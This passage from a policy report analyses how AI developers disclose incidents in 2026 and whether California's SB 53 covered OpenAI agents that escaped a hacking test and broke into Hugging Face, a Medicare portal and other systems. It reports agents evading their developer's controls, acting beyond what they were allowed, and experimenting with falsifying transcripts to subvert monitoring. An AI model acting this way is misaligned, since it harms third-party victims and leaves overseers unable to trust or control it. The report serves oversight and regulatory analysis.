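In other cases the delay came from how OpenAI classified the event. In the spring its agents took over a dormant German wiki site. Company officials knew and chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting relayed in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages, only after outsiders reported it.

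Outsiders can also help detect incidents. Transluce found data on the open web with new details of what OpenAI's agents had done on government sites, and gave it to the company. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and several state governments, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

Contractors that run cybersecurity tests for developers are in a different position because they may hold some of the agents' logs. If a contractor sets up the test environment badly, it may be the first to see that a model has escaped, or the only one able to. It also wants to keep its client and has probably signed a confidentiality agreement, so it has little reason to tell a victim or a government directly. A law under which the reporting period starts when "the developer" discovers an incident should therefore specify whether the contractor's knowledge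 counts. Otherwise the period may not start until the contractor decides to tell its client.

These cases do not show how many incidents remain undisclosed. By the October hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Australian and American bodies named above account for at most seven of these. OpenAI says that a notice does not necessarily mean there was a security incident, and that its published reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. The table probably understates how long disclosure takes, because an incident from June that is disclosed a year later cannot be in it yet.

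## What developers disclose without being compelled

In most cases so far, the developer decided whether and when to tell anyone about an incident. Developers often have understandable reasons to say nothing. In 2026 the industry and the White House tried several ways to get them to share more information without legally requiring it. Employees can also speak up when their company does not, at some risk to themselves.

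### Why a company keeps an incident to itself

In an American lawsuit, each side can force the other to hand over relevant documents before trial. An incident report that engineers wrote in the first few days, which may name the wrong cause, can therefore become evidence against their employer. Companies often have lawyers run the investigation because lawyer-client confidentiality can keep some of the findings out of court. Disclosure can also bring scrutiny from officials. Thirteen days after OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face, fifteen states announced a letter warning OpenAI that it may have broken the law.

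A company that discloses an incident can also lose customers, especially those deciding whether to run its agents on their own systems. A rival that had the same problem and said nothing looks safer. Disclosure can also reveal trade secrets to competitors, since a useful account of how an agent escaped has to describe the model and the test environment.

Publishing an unrepaired flaw also alerts attackers to it, so security researchers usually warn the software's maker first and publish once a fix exists. That risk is a good reason to delay a public statement, but not to keep the flaw from the victim, who has to fix it. The Medicare portal stayed open to the same method for at least 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the breach.

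These costs can keep a company silent even when disclosure would be worth it overall. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose six developers use test environments with the same flaw. Firm A finds that its agents have escaped through the flaw and repairs its own environment. If A publishes, it loses $10 million in legal costs and lost business and gains $1 million in goodwill. The other five can then repair the flaw too, saving each of them $4 million in expected damage.

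| Illustrative outcome, in $ million | Firm A | Other five firms | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| A publishes | −10 + 1 = −9 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 11 |
| A stays silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Firm A does better by staying silent, although the six firms together forgo $11 million as a result. If every firm found and published one such flaw a year, each would come out $11 million ahead (−10 + 1 + 20). But a firm that stayed silent while the other five published would come out $20 million ahead, so each has a reason to leave publishing to the others.

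The risk of exposure changes this calculation. If being caught hiding the incident would cost A $30 million, and the probability of exposure is *p*, silence costs A an average of 30*p* million dollars. Publishing is then cheaper only when 30*p* is more than 9, so *p* must be above 30%. This roughly fits OpenAI's conduct. It quickly notified Hugging Face, which was already looking for the intruder, but was slow to notify Services Australia, which was not looking.

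A private warning to the other five firms would also change the result, because the firm giving it would avoid most of the $10 million cost and the others would still save $20 million. The example leaves out victims and governments, who would learn nothing from a private warning.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares, and with whom

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a private channel of this sort. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All member firms had signed a voluntary sharing agreement by March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A brief of 12 May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), lists three kinds of information that members share:

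- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) or poisoned training data
- threats, meaning who may be trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, or a model's ability to act autonomously

Members may use the information they receive for nine safety and security purposes, such as improving their tests or incident response plans. The Forum also designed the agreement to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which can restrict what competitors tell one another. These rules make it safer for a company to admit a problem to its rivals.

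Outsiders can read the channel's rules but not the messages sent through it. In testimony to Congress, the Forum's director distinguished this private channel from the research on risks and safety practices that the Forum publishes on its website (Meserole, 2026). The May brief attributes concrete improvements at member firms to the channel but gives no examples and no count of the warnings exchanged.

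This makes it hard to know whether the channel helped in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the four developers whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests that year, are all members. An escaped agent seems to fit the category of capabilities of concern. Google's incident happened in May, and OpenAI's staff saw their first warnings late that month, so sharing information quickly might have prompted others to check their test environments before July. The companies may have warned one another, but nothing public shows it.

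Governments cannot rely on the channel either. In May the Frontier Model Forum was still only looking to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners". Two days after the brief, the Forum told a workshop at NIST, the American standards institute, that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

### Should near misses stay voluntary?

In its brief, the Forum accepts that governments may require companies to report serious incidents. It wants a narrow, precise reporting threshold, with definitions tied to concrete kinds of harm and written with input from the companies that would have to report. It argues that near misses and other early signs generally belong in voluntary channels, because broad rules would make important reports hard to find among trivial ones. It also warns that companies will share less with one another if sharing could trigger a legal duty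 to report.

The concern about the volume of reports is reasonable, given that OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations by October. If the law required a report every time an agent did something unexpected, one developer could probably send more than a small office could read. Engineers who expect a regulator to read every odd observation may also write fewer of them down.

But a government would have wanted to hear about the near misses of 2026. When OpenAI's agents reached the internet in late May, a narrow threshold would have let OpenAI decide whether to tell anyone. It gave its full account only after the break-in, which an earlier warning might have helped prevent. A reporting law would bind the Forum's members, so their preference for narrow rules is not surprising, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

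Voluntary reporting of near misses works in aviation, where people who report get legal protection and a neutral agency receives the reports. The Forum cites aviation as an industry to learn from, but its own channel connects competitors and has no such agency. Until AI has one, information about near misses will mostly stay with the companies if reporting is voluntary.

A law could also require full reports of serious incidents but only a regular count of near misses by type. The counts would not overwhelm officials, who could ask for details when a number jumped. The counts would still depend on how each company classified its events, so someone would have to check a sample.

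The Forum also asks for deadlines that allow thorough analysis. That is reasonable when a law requires a company to explain the cause of an incident within days. But the wish for a fuller analysis helped delay OpenAI's warning to Services Australia. The short first report that Wei and Heim suggest would meet the Forum's objection without such a delay.

### The June order on government access to models

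President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to let the government examine their models before release. Agencies must design a framework in which a developer can give officials access to its most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, according to MeriTalk. Under the order, this framework gives agencies no power to require a licence or approval for a new model. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities, which companies may choose to join, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

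Access of this kind helps officials judge a model's capabilities, but they still need someone to tell them what it has done. Even with access, they might have missed the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that carried out most of the attack.

The public cannot tell whether the government uses the framework to ask developers about incidents during testing. The White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in early August but declined to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that critics were concerned Washington might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. On 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

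### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training and speak with staff. If the companies carried this out in full, outsiders could notice incidents themselves and check a company's account of them.

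Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess, and this seems to be the kind of arrangement they meant. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, and it acknowledges that there are no settled standards for access, reporting and funding. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November.

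OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
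| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | One run, although METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

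These are serious evaluators, and OpenAI gave them access voluntarily. But they cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. According to thezvi, this arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

If these terms had applied in late May, when an internal team saw agents reach the internet, they would have limited what evaluators could publish. If a member of that team had told Apollo, Apollo could have published the information only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent evidence. Apollo could still have said that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. Transluce could not have published results about an internal-only prototype like the one that later led the attack. The terms also do not require evaluators to alert a victim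 or a government, so they are better suited to reports some months later than to warnings.

Outsiders with better access can find a lot. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The findings give some reason to doubt OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have caught the July agents more than a day before the break-in, although the exercise did not test that claim.

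Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Records of what agents actually did avoid part of this problem, which is a good reason to give evaluators access to incident records as well as models.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or presidents of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Trump called the document "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

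According to the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the accord at length, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment and to make sure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team is to check that these controls work, an external auditor or evaluator is to assess them independently, and a board committee is to receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

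The drafters clearly had Hugging Face in mind, and the Accord could help companies notice incidents, but each company's reports go to its own board. None of the four commitments includes telling a government, a victim or the public, so a company could follow all of them and still keep a break-in secret. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method.

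Earlier that month, three state legislators had asked developers to negotiate something stricter, a joint safety pact that third parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said the pact should not replace government action.

The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls, and each will aim to convene its board committee. OpenAI already presents its four agreements as part of its compliance. The Accord's other results were still promises in early December. The companies had not yet fully defined the "critical areas" that their controls must cover,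 according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Semafor's reporting.

The companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026). Neither Nvidia nor xAI appeared in the Forum's May list of members. The arrangement could eventually bring more developers into the sharing channel, though governments would still not receive what they share.

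An earlier set of White House commitments gives some idea of what to expect from the 2026 Accord. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments, which included sharing information on potential harms and risks. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) found more red-teaming and watermarking of AI-generated content, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the companies' replies, could not tell whether the companies would have taken these steps anyway. The 2026 Accord has firmer dates but calls for even less disclosure to outsiders.

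### When an employee speaks up

If a company doesn't disclose an incident, an employee may be the only person who can. American law has long protected people who report certain kinds of lawbreaking, such as securities fraud, to the authorities. But a serious AI incident may not clearly break any law, and an employee who reports it may then have no protection.

California's SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, partly fills this gap. It forbids these companies to retaliate against certain employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The same protection applies to reports that the company has broken SB 53. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. However, the law protects only employees whose work involves assessing, managing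 or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a contractor who runs a developer's hacking tests would not qualify. An employee would also struggle to argue that agents reaching the internet in a test posed a catastrophic risk.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people and more kinds of report than SB 53. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and they could report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security even if nobody had broken a law. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue, and companies could not use employment contracts to waive these rights. An engineer worried about the agents in May would have had a better case under this bill than under SB 53, although the company could have disputed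 whether the danger was "substantial".

Both texts protect reports to public authorities and within the company, but not to outside evaluators. This gap became more important in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, according to thezvi. OpenAI told CNBC that the three had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them over how they communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

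Public evidence does not settle who is right, and a company may legitimately punish staff for leaking its secrets. Employees' fear of punishment is damaging either way, because embedded evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. METR's staff may be the people best able to understand an employee's worry, but SB 53 would not protect an employee who took it to them instead of the attorney general. It also would not have protected an OpenAI employee who wrote directly to Services Australia in August.

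## California's SB 53: the first US law in force, and the incident it did not cover

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first American law to make developers of frontier models report serious incidents to a government. Its opening findings list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the legislature's concerns. Six months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. The state office that receives the reports concluded that the law did not require a report, because of a few qualifying words in its definition of a reportable incident.

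### Who has to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the limit by splitting the training into stages. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to train past this limit. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

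Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but only large ones, as defined by revenue, can be fined under the Act for failing to do so. While the bill was before the legislature, business groups objected to the use of revenue, pointing to the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build an influential and possibly risky model.

The duty does not depend on release. An incident involving a model that only the developer's own staff use can be reportable, and the reporting form asks whether internal use was involved. OpenAI's prototype was therefore not exempt merely because the company never meant to sell it. (OpenAI would still have to have trained it past 10^26 operations, counting the work that went into any earlier model it was built on.)

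### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The Act requires reports of four kinds of event, which it calls critical safety incidents. The labels below are shorthand and do not appear in the Act.

- **Weight theft:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
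- **Catastrophic harm:** harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

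Two of these definitions depend on the term catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
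- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that is already public, from lawful federal activity, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

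Suppose agents escaping from a test had knocked out a hospital's patient records. If a patient fell ill after getting the wrong drug as a result, the developer would have to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury, but if staff managed on paper for a week and no patient was harmed, it would probably have nothing to report. Weight theft is also reportable under this definition only once someone is hurt, so the developer would have no duty under it to tell California that a spy had copied the weights of the world's most capable model until that happened.

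Lawmakers narrowed the definitions late in the process. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, lists the changes made to address opponents' concerns. One limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. Others removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A wider definition, possibly left over from an earlier draft, remains in the Act's chapter on whistleblowers, where theft of model weights also counts if it damages property.

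### The clocks and the form

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which houses the state's cybersecurity centre, within 15 days of discovering it. The Act does not define discovery. If the Hugging Face intrusion had been reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the break-in, the report would have been due on 4 August. OpenAI made its public statement on 21 July, two weeks before that date.

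If a developer finds that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has only 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. That authority need not be Cal OES. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the developer must still report the incident to Cal OES within 15 days.

The 24-hour rule can miss imminent harm because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require that harm has already happened. If AI agents had broken into a hospital's systems and were about to interfere with its ventilators, the rule would arguably not require the developer to warn anyone, unless the agents had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth definition describes. The committee's example of an urgent case, a developer finding that its model had helped to make a bioweapon, seems to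 have the same problem if nobody has used the weapon yet. A sensible company would call the police anyway, but the rule is also meant to cover companies that would not.

The form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The Act doesn't require the form to ask when the developer discovered the incident, so Cal OES may be unable to tell from a report whether it arrived on time. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to. OpenAI's statement of 21 July would have easily met these requirements, and OpenAI would not have had to correct its mistaken account of the agents' motive.

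### Who sees the reports

Cal OES must review every report from a developer. Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, but Cal OES can choose whether to review reports from the public. The Act exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's public records law, so both kinds of report are confidential in practice. Cal OES or the state attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing risks to trade secrets and security.

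Victims and foreign governments are not on that list. If a Californian developer reported an incident like the Medicare breach, Cal OES could send the report to the US federal government, but the Act would not require anyone to send it to the Australian government.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because so few companies train models of this size, Cal OES may find it hard to describe an incident in much detail without revealing which company was involved.

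Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, even if no incident has occurred. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to Cal OES. California could in principle have learned about OpenAI's prototype from such a summary before July. But the duty covers only assessments that the developer has carried out. Arnold and Llerena warn that rules of this kind reward companies for assessing less, unless the law also sets a minimum standard. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

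The summaries are more restricted than the incident reports. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and the clause that lets Cal OES pass on incident reports does not mention the summaries. The annual report will not cover them either.

### Applying the definitions to Hugging Face

The table sets the four definitions against what OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR reported about the intrusion.

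| Kind of incident | What happened | Words that stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | The agents took credentials and some internal data, and nobody was physically hurt | "death or bodily injury" |
| Catastrophic harm | Damage fell far short of the Act's figures | more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Loss of control | Agents left their test environment and acted against OpenAI's intentions | "causing death or bodily injury" |
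| Deception | Agents got round OpenAI's restrictions, and some experimented with falsifying their transcripts | "materially increased catastrophic risk", and perhaps the exception for evaluations |

The harm requirement matters most clearly for loss of control. OpenAI lost control of its agents in the everyday sense, and it would have had to report the incident if the definition did not end with "causing death or bodily injury." Deception is the only category that does not require harm, and lawyers can disagree about whether it covers this incident.

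The first condition is that the agents deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought this possible because the agents had tried to pass their developer's test with stolen information. But the agents might also have been using every means available without hiding anything, and nobody outside OpenAI knew at that point which explanation was right. METR's August report strengthened the case for deception by finding that agents had tried out ways to falsify their transcripts. This fits the law's wording about subverting a developer's monitoring fairly well, although the trials were small and obvious.

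SB 53's exception for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to find out how well models could hack, so Arnold and Llerena think the intrusion arguably falls outside the exception. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena seem to have the better reading. Under KQED's reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost any deception by a model as long as some test was running at the time.

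The link to catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three routes to catastrophe that the Act describes. But the manner of the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Arnold and Llerena consider the intrusion far from such an outcome, since its costs were limited and nobody was injured. One could reply that 700 agents cooperating in an attack nobody had ordered gives some indication of what a worse attack would look like. The Act does not specify a baseline for the increase in risk or a way to measure it, so the developer has wide discretion in making the first judgement.

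Even careful summaries of the definition disagree. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for developers' staff, lists deceptive subversion of a developer's controls as reportable and notes the exception for evaluations, but omits the link to catastrophic risk. An engineer who relied on its table might have reported the intrusion. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for the legislature's August hearing, describes reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omits the definition involving deception, the only one that might have applied to the intrusion.

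### The August hearing

Two Assembly committees held that hearing jointly on 10 August, having scheduled it before the intrusion became public. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's homeland security division, told them that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, which did not report his reasoning on each definition.

Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports, so the evidence about falsified transcripts, which matters most to the question of deception, was not yet public. Cal OES has not publicly revised its view. It may well be right, given how demanding the last condition is, but it judged a complicated event when the main published accounts were still the companies' own. This illustrates a problem Arnold and Llerena raised in July, that officials often need a detailed report to work out whether the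 law entitles them to one.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds when the law passed. She also said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Anthropic's testimony at the same hearing is some evidence for wider reporting, because it describes how one company's public disclosure led another to look for and find incidents of its own. Kyla Guru, Anthropic's cyber threats policy manager, said the company had searched 141,000 of its own test logs because of OpenAI's incident, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The search turned up the three breaches Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. According to Mission Local, none of those met SB 53's reporting threshold either.

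### Lowering the threshold

Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, want the duty to report an event to depend on how much the government would learn from it about risk. They suggest covering unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. At a minimum, they argue, developers should report loss of control and the theft of a model even when nobody is hurt. If a law required reports only after mass casualties, officials would learn little from them that was not already in the news.

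They would require a brief notice for a wide range of events and a full account for a narrower set. They also want an agency that can adjust the rules as people learn which events matter, and investigate when a report leaves questions open. SB 53 gives Cal OES neither power over incidents. They think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face intrusion, could wait for a periodic report. The Medicare case suggests caution, since a server's owner needs to know about a security hole long before the end of the quarter. Periodic reports to a state office could still work if developers also had to warn victims at once.

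On 21 August, OpenAI proposed its own changes to SB 53, which would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI defined a serious incident as behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data.

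The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly meet this test, which does not require an injury or a billion-dollar loss. The Medicare breach probably would too, since the agent read non-public program files and settings. The word "could" might also bring in some near misses. But the definition protects only third parties, so it would leave out events that stay inside the developer's network. One such event, the agents' takeover of an OpenAI server that staff found on 5 July, was a better early warning than anything Hugging Face could have supplied.

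The call for monitoring may matter more than the definition. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but it sets no standard for how well they must do it. Better monitoring could also have shortened the roughly 54 days OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach.

### Who would bear the cost

The proposal drew suspicion partly because of OpenAI's record. The company had opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, thinks the extra requirements could form a "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Smaller rivals would need more safety staff, monitoring technology and internal committees, which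 would slow their development. OpenAI made much the same argument to Newsom a year earlier, writing that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

SB 53's existing thresholds weaken the objection, though it has some merit. Few start-ups can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and the legislature could limit the new duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as it did with safety frameworks. The amendments would be a heavier burden if other states copied them with lower thresholds. Kimura acknowledges that the rules might both protect OpenAI's position and be necessary. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a frequent critic of OpenAI, found the company's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

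### The case for a high threshold

Cal OES defends the law as it stands, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Companies can already report ordinary break-ins through other channels, as Hugging Face did when it went to law enforcement. On this view, SB 53 is a law about catastrophes, and a lower threshold would be open to the Frontier Model Forum's objection that trivial reports bury important ones.

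Businesses also worry about fines for honest mistakes. In a joint letter reproduced in the Assembly committee's 2025 analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive. A broad or vague threshold would make such errors more likely, because staff would have to judge many more doubtful cases.

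These are good reasons to keep fines and long investigations for serious cases, but weaker reasons to require a death or injury before a developer must file a confidential four-item form. A short first notice like the one Wei and Heim suggest would address the worry about unknown facts. A threshold based on something observable, such as a model entering an outsider's system without permission, would require less judgement than "materially increased catastrophic risk" does now. It would add some reports, though probably a manageable number if developers could group similar events.

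Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident because it had several ways to trigger a state response. He was running for Congress when he said so, and Mission Local does not quote the provisions he meant. SB 1047's yearly outside audits would at least have given the auditors a reason to look at OpenAI's test environments.

### Whether the law has changed

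OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was already doubtful that lawmakers could act in time. Newsom signed two other AI bills in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, which began as proposals about independent checks on AI by outside verifiers and auditors respectively. There is no clear sign that these bills or any later measures changed what SB 53 makes reportable, so the four definitions appear to be unchanged.

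Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Act requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The department can only make recommendations, and the legislature would have to pass an amendment to change any definition.

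Cal OES can designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting requirements are equivalent to or stricter than California's. Developers may then follow those requirements instead of California's, even if the reports never go to the state.

### What is known of reports so far

Nobody outside the state government and the companies can say how many reports Cal OES has received. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that leads to its reporting portal, explains who can submit what but gives no count. Journalists cannot get the reports through a public records request because the reports are exempt. The number could plausibly be zero, because few events would qualify.

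The annual report due in 2027 may at least give a total number of incidents. A total of zero would be weak evidence of safety, because the count would by design exclude most of the agents' break-ins of 2026.

### How enforcement starts: the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company that only just qualifies as large, one penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The attorney general must first learn of a violation, but SB 53 does not provide for inspections or audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

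The first public test of SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

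OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It said the model lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. Calvin read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

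Whoever was right, the Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both the promise and the description of the model. When an incident goes unreported, outsiders have no such documents to compare, and a victim or an employee has to discover it first. Kodama and Chen point out that general labour law protects any employee in California who reports a violation of the Act to a government agency, not just the risk staff whom SB 53 singles out. That helps only if there is a violation to report, and an employee who knew about the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July would have had trouble identifying a violation of the incident rules.

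The framework rules might be more useful. If OpenAI promised in its published framework to monitor or contain its models in a certain way and did not do so in June and July, it could be penalized for each failure, whether or not the intrusion was a critical safety incident. It could also be penalized for a false statement about following the framework, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general, who is already investigating the intrusion, could bring such a case without proving that anybody was hurt.

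## New York, Illinois and the bills before Congress

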